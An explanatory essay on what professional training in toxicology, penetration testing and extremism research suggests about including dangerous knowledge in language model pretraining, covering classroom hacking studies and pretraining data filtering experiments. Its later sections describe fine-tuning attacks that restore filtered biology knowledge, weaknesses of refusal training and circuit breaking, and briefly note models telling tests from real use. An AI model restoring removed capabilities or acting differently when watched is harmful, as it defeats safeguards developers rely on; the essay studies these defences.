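# What expert training in toxicology, security and extremism research shows about exposing AI models to dangerous knowledge

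## How people are trained on dangerous material, and what a pretraining mixture is

Dual-use knowledge, such as how a toxin acts or how someone breaks into a computer system, can be used to protect people or to harm them. Toxicologists, security specialists and extremism researchers work with it, and their fields have developed controls on how trainees encounter it. The companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a related problem. A model learns from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and these companies have to decide whether that should include text about poisons, attacks and propaganda. The human professions have made such decisions for much longer, so they seem an obvious source of guidance. How much they can offer depends on whether anyone has checked that their controls work, and on whether a model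 resembles a trainee in the ways that matter.

### Three trainees

Nurses at American poison control centres advise the public and doctors about poisonings by telephone. Calls may concern medicines, plants, venomous animals, industrial chemicals or, occasionally, a suspected act of bioterrorism, and the nurses need to know what each does to the body to advise callers on what to do next. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Forging a Poison Prevention and Control System* (2004), trainees attend lectures, read, listen to experienced staff, join hospital rounds and take calls under supervision. After 3 months to a year, they answer the telephone alone. They become eligible for certification later, after 2,000 hours on the telephones and 2,000 calls.

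Doctors who specialise in toxicology study poisons in more depth. The ACGME (2026), which accredits specialist medical training in the United States, currently requires a two-year fellowship in which each doctor cares for at least 200 acutely poisoned patients. The doctor must also learn how toxins injure people and the signs of poisoning by bioterrorism agents.

A penetration tester breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The UK Government's security skills guidance, *Penetration testing*, describes the work as using "the tools and techniques that an adversary might employ", so the tester has to see real flaws and learn to exploit them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Penetration tester* also lists social engineering (tricking people instead of machines) as a task, and notes that people normally come to the job after 3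 to 5 years in security operations.

The third trainee joins the Counter Terrorism Internet Referral Unit, a British police team that looks for terrorist material online and asks platforms to remove it. The public sends the unit thousands of links a year. A case officer has to look at each one, compare it with the Terrorism Act and other law, and decide whether to request its removal or open an investigation. Counter Terrorism Policing's *#JusticeTogether Week*, an interview about the unit, describes images, words and audio that include intense violence and content made to draw viewers to the cause. The officer could not work from a summary, because they have to judge the material itself.

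### How the fields control exposure

Three kinds of control recur. Graded access means giving people more dangerous material or tools only as they meet further requirements. Jihadology, an online archive of jihadist propaganda, works this way. Tech Against Terrorism (2019), which helped to build the archive's access controls, explained that anyone may read the analysis on the site, while outside researchers need permission for the password-protected part. The system accepts registrations from recognised academic and government email domains, and the archive can let in other genuine researchers at its discretion. Someone without an account sees only the title and date of a protected entry, according to Jihadology's *Frequently Asked Questions*. (Biology laboratories have a more elaborate ladder, the biosafety levels.)

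Supervised exposure means working with dangerous material under someone who directs and corrects the work and can stop it. In medical toxicology, the ACGME sets out several levels of supervision. At first the supervising doctor is in the room or follows the case over a live link. Later the supervisor need only be immediately available, and later still may review the case after the trainee has treated the patient. Each programme must specify which competencies a trainee has to show before supervision is reduced. Penetration testers follow a similar path. At what the UK Government calls the "working" level, they run basic tests alone and complex ones under supervision, and at the next level they lead teams.

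Norms about detail are a field's shared rules on which particulars to publish, to whom and when. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in software, sends the software's maker a full technical description of each flaw. The maker then has 90 days to release a fix, under a policy that has since been amended (Google Project Zero, 2019). If it meets that deadline, the team publishes its report 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, the team publishes at the deadline. In a trial that began in 2025, the team also announces each flaw's existence within a week of reporting it to the maker, but withholds anything that would help someone find it (Willis, 2025).

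### Three harms

These controls guard against three risks that are easily confused. The first is harm to the learner. An officer who watches killings all day, for example, may suffer for it. The second is misuse by the learner, as when a tester uses the same skills to attack a system without its owner's consent. The third is leakage. Even if the learner means no harm, the knowledge can reach someone who was never supposed to have it, through the learner or the learner's files.

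Laboratory biology distinguishes biosafety from biosecurity. According to the National Research Council's *Challenges and Opportunities for Education About Dual Use Issues* (2011), biosafety developed to protect laboratory workers and prevent accidental releases, while biosecurity is a newer concern with theft and deliberate misuse. The World Health Organization's definition of "biorisk", which the council cites, combines these concerns by covering accidental infection, unauthorised access, loss, theft, misuse and intentional release.

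These risks deserve separate treatment because a control can work well against one and do nothing about another. Jihadology put its most sensitive files behind a login after concerns that terrorist groups were exploiting the public archive. The login helps prevent leakage, but registered researchers who find the videos distressing get little help beyond the warning screens that the site added at the same time. The police unit's mandatory occupational health assessments help protect officers' health, but would presumably not catch an officer who copied files and passed them on. Extremism researchers outside the police often don't have even that support. VOX-Pol's *Online Extremism and Terrorism Researchers’ Security, Safety, and Resilience* covers 39 researchers, who described a range of harms and no formal system of training or care.

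Well-designed schemes combine several controls. In its *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sets the rules for companies it approves to carry out penetration tests. To address the risk of misuse, every tester needs security clearance, and a named team leader answers for the whole team's behaviour. The company and customer agree on the scope before any test begins. To prevent leaks, the final report must not contain passwords, personal data or anything the customer considers sensitive, and the company must afterwards erase its test data or move it to a secure store.

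The categories sometimes overlap. An analyst who is persuaded by propaganda has been harmed, and if the analyst acts on it, that is also misuse. Still, we can usually identify who is harmed and by whom, which determines what a test of the control would have to measure.

### How a language model learns

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a general-purpose AI model into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, and can remove duplicates, private information and examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Removing selected text before training is called data filtering.

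The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. If it gave the actual next token a probability of p, its penalty is −log p. With natural logarithms, that is 0 when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is one half, and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, so that the penalty on that passage would be slightly lower next time. This runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which can continue almost any kind of text.

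That penalty doesn't depend on what the text is for. It is calculated the same way for a chapter on treating a poisoning and instructions on how to cause one, because both are sequences to predict. Any difference between them for the model has to come from the words themselves, or from what the developer does before and after pretraining.

A pretraining mixture is the chosen sources of the text and their proportions: so much from web pages, so much from books, computer code, scientific papers and so on. Write w for each source's share, with the shares adding up to 1, and L for the model's average penalty on that source. Training then pushes down the weighted sum

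w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …

and a larger share gives a source more pull on the final weights. Filtering out a source altogether sets its share to zero. Developers can also raise a share above what the internet would supply, for instance by running the same text through training more than once.

Even a small share of a pretraining mixture can be a lot of text, because the totals are so large. Suppose a corpus holds 10 trillion tokens and 0.01% of them concern toxicology. That is a billion tokens, or several thousand textbooks, which is more than any human trainee will ever read on the subject, though it would barely be visible in a chart of the mixture.

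Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples. Bengio and colleagues give the example of training a general model further on a large collection of radiological images. Developers also use fine-tuning to shape how a model behaves, turning a base model into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them. In one common method, people judge the model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than pretraining, so a developer can redo it when something goes wrong. A mistake in the pretraining mixture takes much more computing power to fix.

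### Capability and propensity

A model fine-tuned to decline a question may still be able to answer it. Capability is what a model or person is able to do, and propensity is what they are inclined to do. A good penetration tester and a good criminal hacker may have nearly the same capability, so an employer has to look at something other than skill to tell them apart. This is why security clearance exists alongside technical qualifications. The ACGME likewise requires its toxicologists to show a commitment to ethical principles as well as knowledge of poisons.

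People often confuse a model's capability with its propensity. A refusal to discuss a toxin is evidence about propensity. The model may still have the knowledge, and another phrasing or a little more fine-tuning may bring it out. If the model was trying, a wrong answer is evidence about its capability but not its propensity. Testers measure capability by trying hard to get the model's best performance. They measure propensity by giving the model a choice and watching what it does, preferably when nothing marks the occasion as a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, which makes that last condition hard to meet.

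The pretraining mixture could plausibly affect both a model's capabilities and its propensities. Text on how attacks work may teach it a skill, and a large amount of hateful text may change how it behaves on subjects far from those in the text. The three harms have rough counterparts in models. Leakage has the clearest counterpart, since a model can pass on what it learned to anyone who asks in the right way. Misuse by the learner would be a model acting harmfully of its own accord, which matters more now that models work as agents with tools. Harm to the learner fits least well, and its nearest equivalent is damage to the model's own later conduct, which is a change of propensity.

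### What counts as evidence that a practice works

It helps to grade the evidence, because the literature on these practices is very uneven.

The best evidence is measured outcomes, where someone compares the result that matters with and without the practice. Observed behaviour is weaker, because someone other than the learner records what the learner does but nobody follows it through to the result. For example, a few researchers have graded poison centre staff on simulated calls, which shows how staff handle a case but not how real callers fared. Self-report is weaker again. The National Research Council describes a survey of 10,000 life scientists on dual-use research in which 15% of those who answered, 260 people, said they had changed their behaviour in some way because of such concerns. Only about 20% replied, and the council warned against generalising beyond them. Reeve, in *Exposure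 to Online Terrorist Content*, interviewed case officers from the police unit, who mostly judged their own health and wellbeing to be very good, but a sample of serving officers leaves out any who had left because they could not stand the work.

The weakest basis for a training practice is untested custom, and even a universal practice can rest on custom alone. Poison centres are the clearest case. In 2004 every American centre trained its own specialists, and certified centres had to do so under their medical director. Yet the Institute of Medicine found "no standard curriculum or published description" of that training, and essentially no data on whether the centres themselves changed rates of illness or death. Most of the outcome data it did find concerned money, chiefly the savings when a call prevents an emergency visit. Of 738 research abstracts from three years of the field's main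 annual meeting, 11 dealt with education of any sort.

There were decent reasons for the lack of tests. Deaths from poisoning are rare and poisonings are varied, so a study would need a very large sample, and the databases did not match. Few people would agree to withhold supervision from half the trainees. Customary practices may well reflect lessons from old accidents that nobody recorded, so the lack of a test does not prove that a practice fails. But custom is a poor basis for copying a practice into a new setting, because nobody can say which parts of it are effective. Sensible recommendations also need testing. Reeve proposes "supported and staggered exposure" for new officers, which sounds right, but interviews with serving officers cannot show whether it would help.

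Models should do better on this scale, because a developer can train two models that differ only in whether the corpus contained some body of text, and then give both the same test. No one can run that comparison on a toxicologist, who can't be trained a second time from scratch. The weak point is the test. Bengio and colleagues note that test scores often overstate how useful a model is in practice. A model's score on questions about dangerous biology therefore measures its knowledge, but is only indirect evidence of what a malicious user could do with its help.

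### The decisions a designer faces

Someone who designs a pretraining mixture must decide whether to include dangerous material at all, as a college must decide whether to teach its security students to attack systems. If some is included, the designer can still filter out a whole subject, or only the documents or passages that would most help a wrongdoer. The designer also decides how much to include, since even a tiny share of a vast corpus is a lot of text. The material can appear raw or with warnings, explanations and a stated purpose, and the model can train on it early or after learning from safer text. Finally, the developer decides who may use the finished model and with which of its abilities enabled.

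## Whether learners need the dangerous material: the evidence from teaching computer attacks

A college that teaches computer security has to decide whether its students will only build defences or also learn to break into systems. *Incorporating Hacking Projects in Computer and Information Security Education* (Alashwali, 2014) uses an earlier writer's names for the two philosophies. "Defensive assurance" teaches students to design a system that meets a security policy and to prove that it does. "Attack understanding" has them carry out attacks to learn how attackers think, and then look for the same weaknesses in the systems they protect. Most universities now do some of each. *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* (Mink, 2009), a German dissertation comparing ways of teaching security, cites a survey in which most of the introductory courses, in Germany and abroad,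 mixed attack and defence.

### Must a defender know how to attack?

Trabelsi, McCoey and Wang, in *Teaching Offensive Lab Skills*, report a common view among academics and practitioners that nobody can defend a system without a good knowledge of the attacks it may face. Mink adds that attack exercises are easier to set and more motivating, because a teacher can show that a system is insecure by finding one hole in it but can't show in an afternoon that it is secure. Mink also points to cryptography, where very good ciphers appeared only once researchers worked in public and attacked the methods, and to carmakers, who crash cars to make them safer.

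*Why You Should Start with the Offense* (2019) goes further and argues that teaching attack techniques is the best approach for any security programme, even one for future defenders. It also argues that teaching attack and teaching defence cover the same core concepts. If so, a college could choose the approach that reveals less dangerous material, unless students learn those concepts better by attacking, which only a comparison of results can settle.

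The main objection to teaching attacks is that some students will misuse what they learn. Hynninen (2023), in *Student Perceptions of Ethics in Cybersecurity Education*, collects several such warnings, including one that hacking draws students towards crime, and finds that the most forceful are based on the opinions of teachers and security professionals. Legislators have worried too, and in 2007 Germany made it a crime to make, distribute or possess "hacking tools". A professor who taught with such tools joined a complaint to the Federal Constitutional Court. According to Mink, the court dismissed the complaint in 2009 because the law did not cover people who had dual-use tools for a lawful purpose.

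A student can know from a lecture how an attack works, or can know how to carry it out. The best experiment examined the second kind of knowledge, which is more dangerous.

### Two courses at Aachen

Mink ran that experiment in March 2007 at RWTH Aachen, a German technical university. More than 100 people applied for 48 places, and about 42 students took part, most of them in computer science. Mink used a written test to divide them into a group with more prior knowledge and a group with less, and then randomly assigned them to an attack course or a defence course. Nobody told the students that they were in an experiment or that a second version of the course existed. Both three-day courses had the same lectures, on subjects such as network security and malicious software, and differed only in their practical exercises.

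At the end, each student played the new administrator of a company computer. The organisers had planted 12 security holes and configuration errors in it, and the student had to find and fix as many as possible. Three further tasks brought the maximum score to 15 points.

Students in the attack course averaged 6.11 points, and those in the defence course averaged 5.70. If the two courses were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 53% of the time (p = 0.529). Students with little prior knowledge scored almost the same in both courses (5.41 in attack and 5.45 in defence), while more knowledgeable students averaged 6.82 in attack and 5.96 in defence. Perhaps attack exercises suit people who already know the basics, but that pattern could easily be chance as well.

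Other measures favoured the attack course more clearly. Both groups retook the 41-point written test afterwards, and the attack students had gained about 8.6 points, compared with 5.6 for the others. They were also more likely to call their own computer insecure (36% against 14%). Mink calculated statistical significance only for the practical test, which was the decisive measure in the study's design. The difference in written test gains is large enough that it might also have been significant.

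A rough calculation from Mink's confidence intervals puts the true difference on the practical test anywhere between 1 point in favour of the defence course and 1.8 points in favour of the attack course. Either difference would matter when the average score is below 6, so this result does not show that the two courses are equally good. Mink concluded that the data neither confirmed nor refuted the hypothesis, and that someone should repeat the study.

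The experiment also had flaws that could have exaggerated or hidden a difference between the courses. The defence course ran first. Its computers crashed and ran out of disk space, lectures began late, and the teachers had to drop some discussion of the answers. When the attack course ran the following week, they had fixed the worst of these problems and were giving each lecture for the second time, which may explain some of that course's small lead. But the exercises overlapped so much that Mink thought neither course was clearly offensive or defensive, and this would hide a real difference. Some overlap is hard to avoid because administrators use many of the same techniques as attackers.

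Both groups heard the same lectures, so Mink's experiment compares practising attacks with practising defences. It doesn't test whether a defender has to *know* about attacks, because no group went without the theory.

Mink repeated the study in 2008 at Mannheim and Aachen, with a cleaner split between the courses. He added anonymous questions about law and legality, such as whether one may search a website for security holes without being asked to. A random comparison like this could show whether teaching attacks changes students' attitudes to misuse, but Mink left the results for a separate publication. *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (Mink and Greifeneder, 2010) then reported "a tendency in favor of the offensive approach". Later writers have described the evidence less carefully. Alashwali says the paper suggests that teaching attacks produced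 better understanding, and Hynninen, citing a review of the field, writes that an offensive approach "leads to better learning results".

A little evidence comes from people outside the profession. Dalgaard, Janssen and colleagues (2023) built a training platform that teaches the specific methods attackers use to break into systems. In a study with 34 participants, they found promising signs that it motivated people to follow security policies, though motivation may not change what people do at work.

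### Malicious traffic at UAE University

The best evidence on misuse comes from the United Arab Emirates University. *Hands-on lab exercises implementation of DoS and MiM attacks* (Trabelsi, 2011) describes exercises in which students carried out two kinds of attack on a laboratory network with no connection to the rest of the university. A denial-of-service attack makes a computer or network unusable. In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker secretly intercepts communication between two machines. Students' overall performance in the course improved, but each time a class did the exercise, students' laptops sent considerably more malicious packets (small units of network traffic) into the university's ordinary network.

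Trabelsi and Ibrahim wrote about similar exercises in two companion papers from 2013, *A Hands-on Approach for Teaching Denial of Service Attacks* and *Teaching ethical hacking in information security curriculum*. Alashwali gives their main figures. The university's intrusion detection system, which monitors the network for signs of attack, detected considerably more denial-of-service attacks each semester after students had learned the technique. In a survey, 85% of the students said the exercises helped them understand the theory, and about 85% said they had tried the attack outside the isolated laboratory.

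A single rise in bad traffic might be a coincidence, but that is a much less likely explanation for a rise after every exercise, in the kind of traffic that the exercise taught. The students' own admissions also fit this pattern, so it seems safe to conclude that many of them used the attack outside the laboratory.

It is less clear how much the course added. Trabelsi gives no rate for similar students who had not done the exercise, and some of them would presumably have found free attack tools on their own. The timing suggests, though, that the exercise was at least the trigger. We also can't infer from the packets how many students were involved, since a single student can send thousands.

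These figures don't show how much harm the students did. A detection system records attempts, which may not have cut anyone's connection or exposed anyone's password. The survey figure is even harder to interpret, because a student who tried the attack at home on their own second laptop could truthfully say yes. Most of this looks like ordinary curiosity, since the students had just learned the attack and probably wanted to see whether it worked on a real network.

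People who test a man-in-the-middle attack on a shared network out of curiosity can still do harm, because they may intercept the messages of others who never agreed to the test.

Trabelsi and McCoey (2016), in *Ethical hacking in information security curricula*, used logs and surveys and found "potentially a high risk of inappropriate and illegal behavior", but still recommended that courses teach both attack and defence, with steps to reduce the risk. Trabelsi and Alketbi (2013), in *Using network packet generators and snort rules for teaching denial of service*, had already reported both better student performance and a "major ethical concern". So did Trabelsi, Parambil and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching DNS Spoofing Attack Using a Hands-on Cybersecurity Approach*, whose students worked in a controlled virtual network. Trabelsi is an author of all these papers, so they are closer to one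 long observation than to several independent ones. Hynninen, who thinks the fears about teaching hacking are mostly anecdotal, cites two of this group's papers in support of teaching attacks but does not discuss their logs.

### What students say they would do

Alashwali asked about the intentions of her 39 students, all women aged 20 to 24, who were taking a compulsory security course at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. Each small group chose an attack from a list of eight topics and wrote a short paper that included possible defences, and all but one group demonstrated their attack. About half the students said carrying out an attack was easier than they had expected, and 78% of those who answered said the project helped them understand security.

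The students then answered an anonymous survey about whether they might use their new skills against real systems in a way that caused damage or loss to others. Thirty (77%) disagreed, four were neutral, and five (13%) agreed. With only 39 respondents, the true share of such students who would agree could be from about 4% to 27%.

Alashwali also asked what would stop them. Of the 38 who answered, 35 chose religion, 31 ethics, 22 the lack of an incentive and 18 fear of the law. She had asked students to rank their reasons, but many didn't, so she counted how often they chose each one. Fear of the law came fourth, though nearly half of those who answered chose it, and the counts don't measure how strongly each reason would deter them. She warns that Saudi students' strong religious education and the absence of men may have affected the answers.

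The 13% in Saudi Arabia and the 85% in the Emirates come from different questions. Alashwali's question was about causing damage or loss, with theft as an example, while the Emirati question was about trying the attack outside the laboratory. A curious student could truthfully answer no to the first and yes to the second. The exercises and the students also differed, and Alashwali's students were predicting their behaviour while the Emirati students were reporting theirs. To learn how well intentions predict conduct, someone would have to survey a class about its intentions and then log what the same students do.

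For a university, the logs are still a better guide than a survey about harmful intent, because the survey will miss students who cause harm without meaning to.

### Pledges, ethics lessons and isolated networks

As a precaution, Alashwali allowed her students to attack only isolated test networks, their own websites and accounts they had permission to use. Each student signed a pledge to follow these rules, attended a short presentation on Saudi cybercrime law and signed a form confirming that they knew the law. Trabelsi and Ibrahim recommend similar precautions, including a signed code of conduct. These steps are sensible and take little effort. But every student in Alashwali's class received all of them, so we can't tell from her survey whether any of them made a difference.

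Hynninen came closer to testing an ethics lesson. He analysed 110 end-of-course reflections from four years of an introductory course in Finland that mostly used attack exercises. In the fourth year, he added short questions about each tool's legal and illegal uses to the exercises. That year, 88% of the reflections had some ethical content, compared with 56% to 71% in the earlier years.

That result is less encouraging than it sounds because Hynninen counted implicit statements, such as a student's remark that they now had more awareness of cyberattacks. Explicit statements, such as a promise to test only one's own systems, did not increase. They appeared in 39% of reflections in the third year and 38% in the fourth. Hynninen taught the students, coded the texts alone and ran no statistical test, and acknowledges that students may write what they think a teacher wants to read. The study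 also did not measure what students did with the tools.

The evidence for isolated networks has a different gap. Al Kaabi, Al Kindi and colleagues (2016), in *Virtualization based ethical educational platform for hands-on lab activities on DoS attacks*, compared a virtual laboratory with a traditional physical one. Students using the virtual laboratory practised more, needed fewer hours and completed more of the exercises. Those are good reasons to use one, and isolation also protects the live network during class. But isolation, which the exercises in Trabelsi's 2011 paper also used, does not stop students from using the skill on their own laptops after class.

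A large university could run a proper test. All students would do the same attack exercise, but the university would choose at random which classes also received a pledge, an ethics lesson or both. It would assign whole classes, because students in the same room talk to each other. Some classes would do the exercise later in the semester and serve until then as the comparison group that the Emirati studies lack. The university would use its network's detection system to identify attacks. Analysts who did not know which class a student was in would count the students who launched attacks instead of the packets they sent, and would separate attacks on a student's own equipment from attacks on other people's.

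The number of students a study needs depends on the outcome it measures. If 85% of students try an attack outside the laboratory and a pledge cuts that to 60%, a study with about 50 students in each group would probably detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. If the outcome is harmful use, and a lesson cuts it from 13% to 6.5%, the study would need more than 300 students in each group, and even more because students in the same class resemble each other. No single course is likely to be that big, which may be one reason universities rely on untested pledges.

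### What to expect of a model

If this evidence carries over to language models, a model that trains on many worked attacks should become better at attacking, including outside the setting where it learned. A developer could present every attack in the corpus as a classroom exercise on an isolated network, with a pledge at the top, and the text would still teach the attack. Any restraint would have to come from a change in what the model tends to do. The developer would need to check for that change in the model's behavior, because a model's answers about what it would do are no better as evidence than a student's answers on a survey.

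The benefit to defence is harder to predict. At Aachen, students who practised mainly defence found nearly as many faults as those who practised attacks, but both groups had heard the same lectures. A model might keep most of its defensive ability if its corpus explained attacks without working through them. Developers can also remove the text about cyberattacks and test what the model can no longer do, though no one at Aachen tried the equivalent with students.

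## Leaving the material out: what filtering does to a model

Several groups have left a whole subject out of a model's training text, mostly in biology, and compared the result with a model trained on everything. Nobody at Aachen tried the equivalent, which would have been to leave attacks out of the lectures. Filtering removed nearly all of the dangerous knowledge in one experiment and a third of it in another. The results depend heavily on what the researchers removed and how they tested for it.

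### From a definition to a finished model

A developer first has to define the target, which is difficult with dual-use knowledge because any line leaves grey areas on both sides. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) avoided having to define their own target by using WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about harmless knowledge close to what a biological weapon would require. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. They relied on a written "constitution" that defines what counts as harmful.

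The next step is to collect labelled examples. O'Brien's team used 198,184 documents. Experts had labelled some as close to the dangerous subject and others as ordinary biology, and a language model had labelled a batch of general text. Chen's team had no labelled documents for testing its filters, so it generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The harmless documents were the model's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions, and the harmful ones were answers to weapons-related questions from a version of the model that does not refuse.

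The developer uses such examples to train a classifier, a program that scores each document by how dangerous it looks. A corpus holds hundreds of millions of documents, so the classifier must use little computing on each one. O'Brien and colleagues began with a word search for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 relevant documents. About 92% of the corpus contained too few of those terms to need a closer look. A small language model then checked the rest, which took less than 1% of the computing used to train the main model.

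The developer then removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold removes more dangerous text but also more harmless text. Both teams replaced the removed documents so that the filtered and unfiltered models would train on equal amounts of text. Chen's team drew replacements from a larger pool of text. O'Brien's team used documents that the word search had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of science in the corpus roughly the same.

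The last steps are to train the model from scratch and run two kinds of test. One measures the removed knowledge. The other measures adjacent knowledge, meaning legitimate knowledge close to the dangerous kind, because the filter may have removed that too. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

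### Why most of what a filter removes is harmless

Imagine a hypothetical corpus of one trillion tokens, of which 0.1%, or one billion, are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous text and wrongly removes 1% of the harmless text would leave 50 million dangerous tokens, which is a few hundred textbooks by the earlier measure. It would also remove about ten billion harmless tokens, so less than 9% of what it removed would be dangerous.

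In general, if d is the dangerous share of the corpus, c the share of dangerous text that the filter catches, and e the share of harmless text that it wrongly removes, then the dangerous fraction of everything removed is

cd / (cd + e(1 − d))

When the dangerous share of the data (d) is tiny, the share of harmless text wrongly removed (e) matters far more than the share of dangerous text caught (c). Cutting e from 1% to 0.1% would save nine billion harmless tokens, and nearly half of what the filter removed would then be dangerous. Raising c from 95% to 99% would save no harmless text, but it would cut the dangerous tokens left in the data from 50 million to 10 million.

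A classifier for weapons biology wrongly flags virology papers much more often than recipes, so its errors won't be spread evenly. An even loss of ten billion tokens out of a trillion wouldn't matter much. But if the adjacent field in this invented corpus came to 20 billion tokens, and all the errors fell there, the model would lose half of that field.

Because dangerous text is rare, a classifier's test score is also a poor guide to its performance on the full corpus. Chen's team compared its classifiers by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged. A perfect score is 1. The filter in the invented example would score 0.97 on a test set that was half harmful and 0.16 on the corpus itself.

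In Anthropic's tests on synthetic documents, the best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with the constitution (F1 of 0.96). It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues tried using it to recheck documents that a much smaller model (F1 of 0.94) had flagged. This didn't work, and the model they trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the synthetic documents, and they went back to using the small classifier alone.

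### Models that never read the biology

O'Brien's team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, including the weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens came from a mix with more scientific and instructional text.

The team chose to remove too much rather than too little. Its strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the last phase. A weaker version used the classifier in the last phase only and removed 4.96% of documents there. Nearly all of the removed text must have been harmless, since far less than 8% of the web concerns biological weapons.

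The original WMDP-Bio questions could overstate what the models still knew, because always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also built a second test of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options together, and the testers compare the probability it assigns to each answer separately.

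On that second test the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test they did worse than the unfiltered model, but not as badly as models treated with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is a kind of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. Outside biology, the team saw no overall loss on tests of school and university subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

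Filtering also improved tamper resistance, which is how much further training it takes to restore a removed capability. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had consistently failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien's team attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 documents that had supplied the word list, making two passes that took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than the models with circuit breaking did. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

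Training a model to refuse, or scrambling its use of some knowledge, leaves much of that knowledge in the weights, so an attacker only has to uncover it. If the material was filtered out of the training data, the attacker has to teach it to the model.

Teaching it isn't expensive, though. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of these full fine-tuning runs used about $50 of computing. O'Brien's team concedes that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and suggests that the attacker would be limited mainly by the supply of good text. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make, and they are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. The protection therefore depends on how hard the dangerous material is to collect, which will vary a lot by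 subject.

Filtering also didn't stop models from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. The team had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and asked them with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered model. Models with circuit breaking, including those that combined it with filtering, failed even when given the abstract. But no defence held up when models were both fine-tuned and given the abstract.

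O'Brien's team thought this might matter less than it seems, because anyone with a search tool could read the passage without the model's help. That was reasonable for the chatbots of 2025, but it is less convincing for current agents, which can find the passage, work out how it applies and spend hours troubleshooting. A model that can search the web can nearly always consult material that was left out of its training data.

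The team also tried teaching the filtered models falsehoods. It had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents with wrong information and mixed the results into the last phase of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and the models' scores on the dangerous questions often rose. False documents presumably can't teach true facts, so the team suspects that they made the models familiar enough with the field to guess better.

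All of these results come from fairly small models that had no training as assistants and could answer only about half of the original WMDP-Bio questions before filtering. The tests measured recall of facts, and making a weapon requires more than that.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen's team trained pairs of medium-sized models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text. At the filtering threshold the team chose, accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). Guessing gives 25%, so the margin over chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction the team reports.

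As a rough approximation, suppose a test-taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, so its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. By that formula, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered model about 8%, a drop of about a third. The unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to lose, so this is a weak test of what filtering would do to a model that had a lot. If these models also used tricks to score higher, such as choosing the longest answer, some of the filtered model's remaining margin over guessing may not be knowledge, and the filter would have removed more than a third of what the model knew.

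At this threshold, the team found no significant drop in performance in chemistry, biology, prose, code, mathematics or general subjects. It tested chemistry and biology separately because an overly aggressive filter damaged them most. The team left for later work the question of how much of the lost knowledge an attacker could restore by fine-tuning.

The two results are more compatible than they look from the headline numbers. Anthropic's researchers tuned their filter to spare ordinary science and got a modest effect, while O'Brien's team removed material more broadly and got a large one. But the models, corpora and tests also differed, so breadth may not be the whole explanation.

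### Viral proteins, and what happens as models grow

Neither team systematically varied the size of the model, the factor that developers of very large models most need to know about. Maiwald's team did, but with a different kind of model, the protein language model. These models train on the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, and learn to fill in blocks that the trainers have hidden. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. They are small and usually open-weight, and their developers' favoured safeguard has been to filter viruses out of the training data.

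The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. It trained some on the full dataset and others on versions that left out proteins from human-infecting viruses or progressively wider groups, up to all viral proteins and their close relatives.

Filtering made the models worse at filling in viral proteins but barely changed their performance on non-viral ones. The effect grew with model size, mainly because the unfiltered models improved more on viral proteins as they grew than the filtered models did. For example, the team tested how well the models predicted mutations' effects by comparing each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory results. Between the smallest and largest sizes, models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on the others. Maiwald and colleagues note that earlier studies of filtering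 in language models, with up to 1.8 billion and 5 billion parameters, found the same trend.

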